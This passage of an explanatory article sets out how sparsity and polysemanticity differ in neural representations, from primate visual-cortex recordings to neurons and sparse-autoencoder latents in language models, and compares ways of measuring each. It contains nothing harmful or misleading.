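# Sparsity and polysemanticity as separate properties of distributed neural representations

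## What does a single unit contribute to a distributed representation?

A neural network, whether a brain or a computer program loosely modelled on one, consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another. Each unit's activity rises and falls with whatever the network is processing. Sparsity is how seldom a unit is active, or how few units are active at once. A unit is polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

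Neuroscientists record single cells to find out what a brain region does. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained AI models work internally, do much the same with artificial units. Both want to infer what a unit represents from the inputs that activate it, and how well they can do this depends on how the network distributes information across its units.

### Units, features and the response matrix

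A unit is any single component whose activity one can record, such as a biological neuron or one element in a layer of an artificial network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is a car" or "is in French".

The term "feature" is loosely defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper has the third in mind but concedes that it is slightly circular. The choice of definition affects which units count as polysemantic. If any function counts, "cat or car" is a feature, and a unit that responds to both has a single meaning. If only humanly understandable properties count, a unit that tracks something people have no word for will seem to respond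 to unrelated things. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds a causal condition. A feature must predict the presence of a concept, and changing the feature must also change the model's behaviour where that concept matters.

Measuring any of this starts with the response matrix, a table with one row per unit and one column per input. The example below shows invented activities for three units and five photographs.

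| | Cat's face | Cat's legs | Front of a car | Dog's face | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A row shows how one unit responds to many inputs. Unit 2 is active for one photograph in five, and unit 3 is active for all of them. A column shows how all the units respond to one input. For example, the front of a car excites units 1 and 3. Sparsity can be measured across a row (lifetime sparsity) or down a column (population sparsity), and the next section gives the formulas.

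### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent a set of things is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation. They defined a distributed representation as one in which a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

In 1986, one argument Hinton and colleagues gave for distributed codes was that they help a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". If many of the same units are active for "gorilla", the network will automatically tend to predict that gorillas like onions too. Sharing units between unrelated items does harm, which Hinton and colleagues called interference.

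In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated the range of possible codes by showing four ways to represent sixteen items (four shapes, each in four colours) with units that are either on or off. Olah (2023) revisited these examples in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*.

Thorpe's local code has sixteen units, one for each coloured shape. It is wasteful but very flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, and a later unit that only sums weighted inputs can pick out any set of items, for instance black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

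The semi-local code has eight units, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and a red circle switches on two of them. This code needs half as many units as one with a unit for each combination, but it doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape when two objects appear together. A red circle beside a blue square switches on the same four units as a blue circle beside a red square. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes the same ambiguity for points on a plane. If one group of units codes the horizontal position and another the vertical, the code for two points shown together doesn't specify which horizontal position goes with which vertical position.

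The highly distributed code needs only four units, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Every pattern is used, so each unit is on for exactly eight of the sixteen items, and those eight may have nothing in common. The semi-distributed code uses two separate small groups of units, one shared by all the colours and the other by all the shapes. For example, units A and B together might represent green, and D and E together might represent square.

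| Code | Units | Units on for one item | What switches a unit on | Composition | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | One coloured shape | No | No |
| Semi-local | 8 | 2 | One colour or one shape | Yes | No |
| Semi-distributed | Fewer than 8 | Varies | A few colours or a few shapes | Yes | Yes |
| Highly distributed | 4 | 0 to 4 | Eight items, perhaps unrelated | No | Yes |

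Olah argues that Thorpe's codes do not lie on a single line from local to distributed, although their labels suggest one and the number of active units does seem to grow along it. His reason is that the semi-local and highly distributed codes save units in different ways. The semi-local code uses composition, describing each item as a combination of independent features that each have their own unit. The highly distributed code uses superposition, which means that it represents more features than it has units. Its patterns stand for whole coloured shapes, which are also the features of the local code, and it has no separate representation of "green".

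The two strategies compete for patterns of activity. With m on-off units, there are 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can be at most m. If exactly one feature is present at a time, n features need only n patterns, so n can be as large as 2ᵐ. Four units, for example, have sixteen patterns, which is enough for four features that combine freely or sixteen features that occur one at a time. If at most two features can occur together, there is room for five (one pattern for none, five for one feature alone, ten for the pairs). These counts show only how many features fit, and recovering them when there are more features than units takes a nonlinear step, as Olah points out. A mixed code is possible when each feature is rare in the data, because most combinations never occur and the network can reuse their patterns.

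Whether a code counts as local also depends on what we take it to represent. The semi-local code is local for colours but distributed for coloured shapes. Before Olah's note, Spratling (2005) had also criticised the terms "local" and "distributed", arguing in *Local versus distributed* that they invite misinterpretation and describe neural coding strategies poorly.

The fact that a property is easy to decode from a set of units does not show that any of those units is there to represent it. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a weighted sum of unit activities. A probe for "red" would succeed perfectly on Thorpe's local code by adding up the four units for red things, yet in Olah's view this code has no "red" feature.

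### The cat and car neuron

The standard example of a polysemantic unit is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image to excite a neuron as strongly as possible, to check whether these share a subtle property, such as a curve common to a cat's face and a car's bonnet. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of such a property.

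This neuron responds to three features, but two of them are parts of a cat, and the neuron is polysemantic because it also responds to a car. Responding to several features is not enough to make a neuron polysemantic. InceptionV1 also contains neurons that respond to a dog's head whether it faces left or right, and Olah and colleagues treat these as genuine detectors of one thing with two cases. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call such units "faceted". They contrast a cutlery neuron, which responds to knives, forks and spoons, with a neuron that responds to dice and poetry. They admit that the distinction is subjective because they have no formal account of what makes inputs share a meaning. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) includes a similar caution that whether a neuron is judged "monosemantic" (one coherent feature)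 or "polysemantic" depends on which inputs the researchers tried, how they judged the responses, and how finely they divided up meanings.

Polysemantic units make it harder to trace a network's workings from one unit to the next. Olah and colleagues write that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single connection is effectively twenty-five connections that can't be considered individually.

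### Three ideas that often merge

People use "polysemantic", "distributed" and "in superposition" almost interchangeably. A little matrix notation keeps them apart. Elhage and colleagues treat each feature as a direction in the space of unit activities. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ and has direction Wᵢ, the activity of the whole layer is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ.

The feature directions form the columns of a matrix W, which has one row per unit and one column per feature. A unit is polysemantic if its row has large entries in several unrelated columns. A feature is spread over several units if its column has large entries in several rows. If W has more columns than rows, the layer is in superposition, and the columns cannot all be at right angles to one another. As a result, when one feature is present, some others will usually appear to be faintly present too.

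Gurnee and colleagues call polysemanticity and the spreading of a feature local notions, because a researcher can demonstrate them on one neuron or one feature. To show that a neuron is polysemantic, the researcher only has to find two unrelated kinds of input that excite it. To show that a feature is spread out, the researcher checks that no single neuron detects it well but a handful together do. Superposition is global because it is a claim about the shape of W, and proving it would require identifying more features than the layer has neurons. Experimenters observe the response matrix, whose columns are inputs, but they do not observe the columns of W.

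Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in a small language model that respond to the phrase "social security" and mostly ignore other phrases containing just one of the two words. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, some of them more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. This example directly shows both polysemantic neurons and a feature spread across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues relied on an estimate to argue that the layer also has more features than neurons. They reckoned that the language model GPT-3, which has about five million neurons, probably stores information about more named people than that, in addition to everything else it represents. The estimate is persuasive, but it does not identify the individual features, and Barez and colleagues still class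 superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

In superposition there are more features than neurons, so if every feature excites some neuron, the average neuron responds to more than one feature. The features that share a neuron may or may not be related. Superposition is also possible when each feature is confined to a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a hundred neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, for a total of two hundred features in a hundred dimensions. Since a text is hardly ever both, the model could use the context to work out which feature a neuron is representing.

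In the other direction the implication fails, and a unit can be polysemantic, or look it, in a layer with no superposition at all:

- The features may be no more numerous than the units but lie at an angle to them, so that each unit picks up a bit of several.
- Training may mix features together even when there are neurons to spare. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose although the features did not outnumber the neurons.
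- The computation may call for a mixture. A network can multiply two numbers x and y by way of the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a unit that computes part of (x + y)² will respond when x is large and also when y is large. The problem has only two dimensions, and two suffice.
- The observer may lack the concept. A unit that tracked the entropy of a physical system would respond when the system warmed up and also when two gases mixed. To someone who had never studied thermodynamics these would seem unrelated.

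In the last case, unlike the others, a better-informed observer would withdraw the verdict. The mixed multiplication unit is arguably similar, since one could treat x + y as the natural feature.

### The choice of axes

A code with two units illustrates the first item on that list, features at an angle to the units. Suppose a car produces the activities (1, 0) and a cat (0, 1), so that each unit has one meaning. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, a car produces about (0.71, 0.71) and a cat (−0.71, 0.71), and the second unit responds equally to both. The rotation loses no information, because the two patterns are as far apart as before and a later layer could recover the original values with suitably rotated weights. But the second unit has become polysemantic, and it is active twice as often. Sparsity and polysemanticity therefore both depend on the axes used to describe the code. *From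 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a single coordinate "can cut across several meaningful directions".

The axes are arbitrary in some parts of a network, such as the residual stream of a language model, the running total to which every layer adds its output. If the stream were rotated and whatever reads from it undid the rotation, the model would behave the same, so there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to mean anything. The axes matter in the MLP (feed-forward) layers because a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, for example by setting negative values to zero, and a rotated version of the layer would no longer compute the same thing. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of that basis. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't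 guarantee that they will. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this effect with two-word phrases like "social security". The best fifty individual neurons in a layer detected the phrases better than the best fifty directions from a randomly chosen set of axes, which suggests that individual neurons are worth studying even where many of them are polysemantic.

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for better axes, and more of them. They train this separate network on the activities of one layer of a model. It converts those activities into a larger set of units, called latents, and rebuilds the originals as a weighted sum of directions, one per latent. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises activity in the latents, so that only a few are active for any one input. If the layer has d dimensions, the autoencoder usually has a whole-number multiple of d latents. A latent is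 a unit like any other, with its own row in a response matrix. Barez and colleagues report that many latents are much more monosemantic than individual neurons. They also warn that the method can find interpretable latents where there is no superposition, so its success does not prove that the original layer had more features than dimensions.

For a biological cell, a neuron in a language model or a latent, we can ask how often the unit responds and how closely related the inputs it responds to are. The activities in its row of the response matrix are enough to determine how often it responds. Determining how related the inputs are also requires the column headings and some way to judge their similarity. Suppose the third photograph in the table of invented activities had shown a kitten instead of the front of a car, with every number the same. Unit 1 would respond as often as before, but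 it would no longer be polysemantic.

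## How is sparsity defined and measured?

Researchers use "sparse" for several different properties. Lifetime sparsity is how concentrated one unit's activity is on a few of many inputs, and there are several ways to calculate it as a single number from the unit's row in the response matrix. Population sparsity is how concentrated the activity for one input is on a few of many units. Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature occurs in the data. Functional sparsity is how few units a network needs, on a given input, to produce nearly the same output as the full network. Neuroscientists usually write "sparseness", and some call lifetime sparsity "selectivity".

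### One formula for rows and columns

A widely used measure, the Treves-Rolls measure, grew out of the theory of memory networks, where the sparsity of the code helps to determine how many memories a network can store. Rolls and Tovee (1995) brought it to recordings from the temporal cortex of monkeys. For a unit with responses r₁ to rₙ to n inputs, the activity fraction is

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²).

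Suppose a unit responds with strength 1 to k of n inputs and stays silent for the rest. The mean response and the mean squared response are then both k/n, so a = (k/n)² / (k/n) = k/n, the fraction of inputs that activate the unit. When responses vary in strength, n × a acts as an effective number of activating inputs, and weak responses add little to it. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* lists two advantages of this measure: it works for both on-off and graded units, and it assumes nothing about the distribution of responses.

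Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, rescaled the activity fraction so that higher values mean a sparser response:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n).

S is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every input and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. In the earlier table of invented activities, unit 1's responses are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.48 and their mean square is 0.388, so a is 0.59 and S is 0.51. The effective number of inputs is 2.97, slightly less than the three photographs the unit responds to. Unit 2, which responds only to the dog, has an S of 1, and unit 3, which responds to every photograph, has an S of 0.06.

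The same formula gives population sparsity if r₁ to rₙ are the responses of n units to one input. The column for the front of a car has an S of 0.55. The column for the empty road has an S of 1, because only unit 3 responds to it.

Equivalently, a = 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the responses divided by their mean. S is therefore high when responses vary a lot relative to their mean. If every response doubles, S stays the same. If the responses follow an exponential distribution, in which stronger responses become steadily rarer, the standard deviation equals the mean and S is about 0.5.

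Vinje and Gallant used S to study V1, the first visual area of the cortex. They recorded from 61 neurons while macaques watched movies that imitated what a monkey sees as its eyes move over a natural scene. The mean S was 41% when a movie covered only the part of the visual field that drives a neuron directly, and 62% when the movie was four times as wide. Showing more of the surrounding scene thus made these neurons respond more selectively.

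### Two ways to arrange the same activity

Lifetime and population sparsity can come apart completely, even in a code with four units and four inputs. In code A, each unit responds to one input:

| Code A | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In code B, unit 1 responds to everything and the others are silent:

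| Code B | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both codes have exactly one active unit per input, so their population sparsity is the same, but code A identifies the input while code B carries no information about it.

| Measure | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Population S of each input | 1 | 1 |
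| Lifetime S of each unit | 1 | 0 for unit 1, undefined for the rest |
| Units active for an average input | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Inputs that activate an average unit | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |

The lifetime S of a silent unit is undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The last two lines of the table agree because each is the number of ones in the matrix divided by sixteen, whether counted by row or by column. The average fraction of active entries therefore describes the whole matrix and cannot distinguish lifetime from population sparsity.

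Swapping the rows and columns of code B gives the reverse case. All four units then respond only to input 1, so each has a lifetime S of 1, but input 1 activates the whole population.

Something like code B occurs in trained networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes small language models in which only a fixed number of MLP neurons can be active at a time. When that number was eight, 3.5% of the neurons were "dead" (never active) in a model with an MLP width multiplier of 32, and 22.9% were dead in a model with a multiplier of 64.

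### Counts, kurtosis and the Gini index

The simplest alternative to S is to count the active units. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) defines activity sparseness as one minus the fraction of units whose activity exceeds a threshold. This measure is easy to interpret and most closely matches what most people mean by few units being active at once. However, it requires a threshold and ignores how strongly the active units respond.

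Kurtosis describes the shape of a distribution. With r̄ as the mean response, it is

K = mean of (r − r̄)⁴ / (mean of (r − r̄)²)² − 3.

Subtracting 3 makes K zero for a normal distribution. K is large when most of the variation comes from rare, extreme responses. Because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, K does not depend on the baseline or scale of the activity. For an on-off unit that is active on a fraction p of inputs, K is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is the same whether the rare state is on or off. Units that are active 1% and 99% of the time both have a K of about 95, but S is close to 1 for the first and close to 0 for the second.

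The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. To compute it, one sorts the n magnitudes from smallest to largest, c₁ to cₙ, and takes

G = 1 − 2 Σ (cⱼ / Σc) × (n − j + ½)/n,

where j runs from 1 to n. If everything is equal, G is 0. If a single entry holds everything, G is 1 − 1/n. For an on-off unit G is simply the fraction of inputs that leave it silent, which is also the value of 1 − a. For graded responses the two differ slightly. Unit 1 in the photograph example has a G of 0.43 and a 1 − a of 0.41. The Gini index ignores the overall strength of the responses and, since it uses magnitudes, their sign.

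Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, which they explain in terms of wealth. Sparsity should fall when the rich give to the poor and when everyone receives the same sum. It should rise when one person becomes enormously rich and when people with nothing join the population. Multiplying everyone's wealth by a constant or adding an exact copy of the population should leave sparsity unchanged. Only the Gini index met all six criteria. Kurtosis, in a version that does not subtract the mean, failed several, including the one in which the rich give to the poor.

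S was not one of the fifteen measures, but it is closely related to the Hoyer measure, which was one of them and failed only the copying test. Both are functions of (Σr)²/Σr², so they rank any two units in the same order if both units were measured on the same number of inputs. S also fails the copying test. The responses (1, 0) have an S of 1, but copying them to get (1, 1, 0, 0) lowers S to 0.67. S fails because of its denominator, 1 − 1/n. Without it, the measure is 1 − a, which passes all six tests, as one can check from its formula. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* uses this simpler version. With thousands of inputs, the denominator is almost exactly 1, and the choice between S, 1 − a and the Gini index matters much less than the choice between any of them and kurtosis.

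### Lifetime sparsity is a poor guide to population sparsity

For many years, neuroscientists could usually record only one cell at a time, so they could measure only lifetime sparsity, although theories of efficient coding were often about population sparsity. Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) examined whether lifetime sparsity could be used to estimate population sparsity. For several coding schemes modelled on biology, they computed the lifetime kurtosis of the units and measured population sparsity with kurtosis, the Treves-Rolls measure and a thresholded count. The three population measures agreed closely with one another, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparsity.

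Codes made of units that respond to small oriented edges, as many V1 cells do, had rather low population sparsity, even though the units had high lifetime kurtosis. This did not fit the common view of V1, because people had often assumed that codes made of such units must also be population-sparse. The codes with the highest population sparsity used principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much of the variation between images each one captures. This is probably because the leading components respond strongly to almost every image and dominate the rest, much as unit 1 does in code B.

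Lifetime measures can stay the same while the population's responses change. If one unit's activity increases a hundredfold for every input, its lifetime S and kurtosis do not change, but it dominates the population's response to every input that activates it. Shuffling responses across inputs, separately for each unit, also preserves all the lifetime measures but changes which units are active together.

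Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011) tested three assumptions about sparse codes by recording from macaque areas V1, V2 and V4 while the animals viewed natural images. The first was that a code with high lifetime sparsity needs few action potentials, the electrical pulses with which neurons signal. They showed that it can use any number, because rescaling the responses leaves lifetime sparsity unchanged. The second was that lifetime-sparse codes are also population-sparse, but they found that the two kinds of sparsity need not be correlated. The third was that the brain maximises lifetime sparsity. If so, one might expect it to rise from V1 through V2 to V4 as processing advances, but it did not. Firing rates during a demanding visual task were also higher than theoretical estimates based on the brain's energy budget.

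The distributions of responses in all three areas were close to exponential. An exponential distribution carries the most information for a given mean firing rate, so Willmore and colleagues suggested that neurons maximise information within a limit on energy use. This fits the data, but they inferred it from the distribution's shape and did not test it by changing the energy supply. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites the finding that sparseness does not rise from V1 to V4 as one of several signs that the visual cortex uses a distributed, only moderately sparse code.

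Berkes and colleagues found that lifetime and population sparsity in V1 both decreased with age in 15 ferrets between eye opening and adulthood. In rats, both increased under anaesthesia. Each result is the opposite of what their model of an optimally sparse code predicted. But *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* reports that a model can become less sparse by such measures while learning a sparse code. A fall in measured sparsity during development is therefore weak evidence against sparse coding.

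A larger data set allowed a direct comparison of rows and columns. In *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) recorded the responses of 674 neurons to the same 806 photographs, in an area that macaques use to recognise objects. The table gives median values. For the "rescaled" column, they divided each neuron's responses by its mean response.

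| Measure | Lifetime | Population | Population, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Kurtosis | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |

Population sparsity was higher than lifetime sparsity on both measures, S and kurtosis. When Lehky and colleagues removed the differences in mean firing rate, the gap shrank by about three quarters as measured by S, but by only about a fifth as measured by kurtosis. They attribute most of the gap to differences in how widely individual neurons' responses vary. Franco and colleagues had earlier found the two kinds of sparsity to be equal in a smaller sample from the same brain region.

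Berkes and colleagues write that the two averages are identical if the units are statistically independent. This also requires all the units to have the same distribution of responses. In code B, the units never vary and so are trivially independent, yet their lifetime and population sparsity differ as much as possible.

### Pseudosparse codes

Lehky and colleagues gave a simple example of how unequal firing rates can distort measures of population sparsity. Suppose that, for every stimulus, 99 neurons fire 10 times per second and one fires 100 times per second. The population S is 0.41 and the kurtosis is about 95, although the responses carry no information about what the animal sees.

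Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, looked for this effect in real recordings. Their index of pseudosparseness is the average correlation between all pairs of columns in the response matrix, where each column holds the population's responses to one stimulus. The index is 1 for code B and −0.33 for code A, and it would approach zero in a larger code of the same kind as A. Across fifteen sets of recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. The same neurons tended to be the most active whatever the animal was looking at. In one animal's V1, the correlation between neurons' average responses to striped patterns and their average responses to natural images was 0.99.

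To find the cause, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno simulated neurons that each prefer one region of an abstract stimulus space and that differ in their baseline activity. The simulated population had an index of 0.74. When they gave every neuron the same baseline, the index fell to 0.33, and it fell further when the stimuli covered more of the space. So the effect may come partly from fixed properties of the cells and partly from showing them too narrow a range of stimuli.

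They conclude that earlier reports of sparse coding should be re-examined, and their case is strong for population sparsity, because a high value could come from a fixed group of highly active neurons. They also argue that the visual cortex encodes much less information than sparse coding would imply, but the index alone cannot establish this. Adding constant baselines of 0, 2, 4 and 6 to the four units of code A raises its index from −0.33 to 0.97, yet the patterns for the four inputs differ from one another exactly as much as before, and a later layer could subtract the baselines. Whether real neurons lose information in this way also depends on how noisy they are.

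### Choices that change the result

Rescaling each unit is one of several choices that can change a sparsity figure even though the network is unchanged. Dividing by the mean response removes the problem of the 99 neurons, but Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno object that it also pushes their index artificially close to zero and so hides the highly active neurons. Rescaling makes sense for studying which inputs each unit prefers, but it is a mistake for measuring how much activity an input causes or what signal the next layer receives.

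How often a unit counts as active depends on the threshold. In the photograph example, unit 3 is active for all five photographs if any value above zero counts, for two if the threshold is 0.45, and for one if it is 0.55. Hurley and Rickard consider counting exact zeros useless for noisy data because it treats a tiny value like a large one. But it works for some artificial networks, such as those that use ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 82% and 93% of activations were exact zeros in two language models that use a squared version of ReLU. Most current language models use smoother functions, such as GELU and SiLU, that almost never produce an exact zero, so without a threshold nearly every neuron would count as active on every input.

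A threshold can also depend on the data. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports on 1,225 neurons in one macaque and 982 in another, and counts a neuron as active when its response exceeded half of its highest response. By this standard, an average image activated fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, which is much sparser than earlier estimates from single cells. But a neuron's highest response tends to increase with the number of images shown. If responses are exponentially distributed, a neuron will exceed half its peak for about 9% of images in a set of 100 and about 0.9% in a set of 10,000, although its S is about 0.5 in both cases. The 0.5% figure is therefore comparable only with figures based on the same criterion and a similar number of images.

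Negative activations can put S outside its permitted range. For the responses (1, −1, 1, −1), the mean is zero, so a is 0 and S is 1.33. If one takes absolute values first, as Berkes and colleagues do, S is 0. If one sets the negative values to zero, S is 0.67. The choice between these methods depends on whether a negative value should count as a response. This problem arises in language models, whose neurons can take negative values, and in the brain when researchers subtract a cell's baseline. In the study of 674 neurons, about 12% of those with a known baseline produced large decreases in firing more often than large increases. The V1 neurons in *Dual-feature selectivity* use their whole range, increasing their firing for one kind of feature and decreasing it for another.

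Subtracting a baseline can change S considerably. Unit 3 in the photograph example never falls below 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 as the unit's resting level raises its S from 0.06 to 0.43, while its kurtosis stays the same.

The choice of stimuli affects lifetime sparsity more than population sparsity. When Lehky, Kiani and colleagues added 100 extra responses to each neuron's data, drawn from the quarter of images that excited it most, the mean lifetime kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47. A comparable change to the population data hardly altered the population kurtosis. Small samples also make kurtosis too low, because they tend to miss the rare strong responses it depends on. In the V1 recordings of Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, population kurtosis for natural images was about 3 with 66 neurons and about −0.6 with ten. The time window used to measure responses also affects sparsity. When Vinje and Gallant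 averaged each neuron's responses over each simulated fixation instead of using single movie frames, the mean S for the widest movies fell from 62% to 45%.

Finally, one has to decide how to treat silent units. Leaving them out of the average lifetime S would give code B a value of 0, and assigning them the maximum of 1 would give it 0.75. Electrode recordings leave out cells that never fire, because electrodes cannot detect them. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed such cells, but argue that there were probably few, since the distribution of selectivity in their data showed no sign of a second peak at the sparse end. In an artificial network every unit can be observed, but whether a unit is silent still depends on how long it is observed. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead if it stays at zero for an entire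 training step of just over a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A neuron that responds only to a very rare word would meet this definition too. At the penalty on activity that the paper recommends, more than 30% of neurons were dead by this definition.

### The rarity and spread of a feature

A feature present in a fraction p of the inputs has a feature sparsity of 1 − p. This value depends only on the data, not on the network. Measuring it requires knowing which inputs contain the feature, and the response matrix does not include that information.

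The rarer a feature is in a sample, the higher the lifetime sparsity of a unit that detects it perfectly. A perfect detector for French text would be active on 1% of a collection that is 1% French and on half of one that is half French. A difference in lifetime sparsity between two units may therefore reflect only how common their features are in the sample.

How widely a network spreads a feature over its units is a separate question again. In the notation for superposition, feature i has a direction Wᵢ, with one weight w for each unit. The participation ratio of those weights is

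PR = (Σw²)² / Σw⁴.

If k units share the feature equally, each with weight w, the ratio is (kw²)² / (kw⁴) = k. If four units have weights 3, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/84, so the feature counts as belonging to about 1.7 units, although all four carry some of it. The formula is the same as the one for n × a, the effective number of inputs, with w² in place of r.

The participation ratio is computed from a column of W and population sparsity from a column of the response matrix, so the two can differ widely. If an input contains fifty features and each is encoded by a different single unit, every feature has a participation ratio of 1 but fifty units are active. Experimenters have to estimate the weights, for instance with a linear probe, and any error in the estimate affects the ratio.

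The participation ratio is the reciprocal of the version of kurtosis that Hurley and Rickard tested, so it fails one of the same tests. It can fall when the weights become more equal. For example, the weights 0.31, 0.99 and 2 are slightly more equal than 0.3, 1 and 2, but their participation ratio is slightly lower (1.518 against 1.523). The effect is tiny here, and the ratio remains a convenient summary when the differences between features are large.

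### Functional sparsity

These measures describe activity or weights, but do not show whether the network uses a weak activation. To test this, researchers measure functional sparsity: they remove the weaker activations, let the network finish its computation and observe how much worse its output becomes.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, developed a procedure that works for models without exact zeros. For each input, they rank the activations in a layer by absolute size, keep the smallest set that makes up at least a fraction p of the total, and set the rest to zero. Suppose the sizes are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which total 10. With p at 0.9, the procedure keeps the three largest, so the sparsity is 40%. With p at 0.8, it keeps two, so the sparsity is 60%. They apply the same p to every layer, run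 the model on a set of standard tests, and repeat this for many values of p. The critical sparsity is the highest at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance.

Critical sparsity replaces an arbitrary threshold on activity with a tolerance for damage to performance. The tolerance is also arbitrary, but it is easier to interpret and allows comparison between models whose activations have different scales. Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity varied substantially between tasks, so each value applies to a model on a particular task. It also depends on how damage is measured. A model may still choose the right answer but give it less probability, in which case its accuracy stays the same while its loss, which depends on that probability, gets worse.

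The procedure treats small activations as the least important, which is a reasonable first guess, but a neuron's effect also depends on the weights connecting it to later layers. A better selection method might remove more neurons for the same damage, so critical sparsity is best treated as a lower limit on how many neurons can be removed.

The effect of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Unit 1 in code B is always 1. Setting it to zero could badly disrupt a later layer that relies on that constant, whereas replacing it with its average would change nothing. Ablating to zero therefore tests whether the network depends on a unit's activity, while ablating to the average tests only whether it depends on the variation in that activity.

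Functional sparsity is closer to population sparsity than to lifetime sparsity, because the procedure chooses a new set of units for each input. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) points out that zeroing weak activations amounts to deleting those neurons from the network for one token. The deleted neurons vary over a long text, and even when the method removes only 10% of activations at a time, it is hard to find neurons that it never removes. A model may therefore need few neurons for any one token but nearly all of them over a page.

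Another way to measure sparsity is to count the neurons in a single set that is enough for all of a task's inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. Those neurons matter for that task, but they may be active just as often on unrelated text.

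## How is the relatedness of a unit's responses defined and measured?

Unlike lifetime sparsity, polysemanticity depends on what the inputs are. The feature count is the number of distinct features a unit responds to, related or not. Relatedness is how similar the things that drive a unit are to one another, under a stated measure. The neuron for knives, forks and spoons has a feature count of three and high relatedness, while the neuron for dice and poetry has a feature count of two and low relatedness.

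It is easy to count the features a neuron responds to in small artificial networks, where the experimenter chooses the features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) presents one feature at a time and divides a neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features. The ratio is 1 for a neuron that responds to one feature and 1/k for a neuron that responds equally to k of them. It does not depend on which features they are, so the cutlery neuron would score 1/3 and look less monosemantic than the neuron for dice and poetry, which would score 1/2. Nobody has a complete list of features for a brain or a large language model, so most measures start from the inputs.

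### A general recipe

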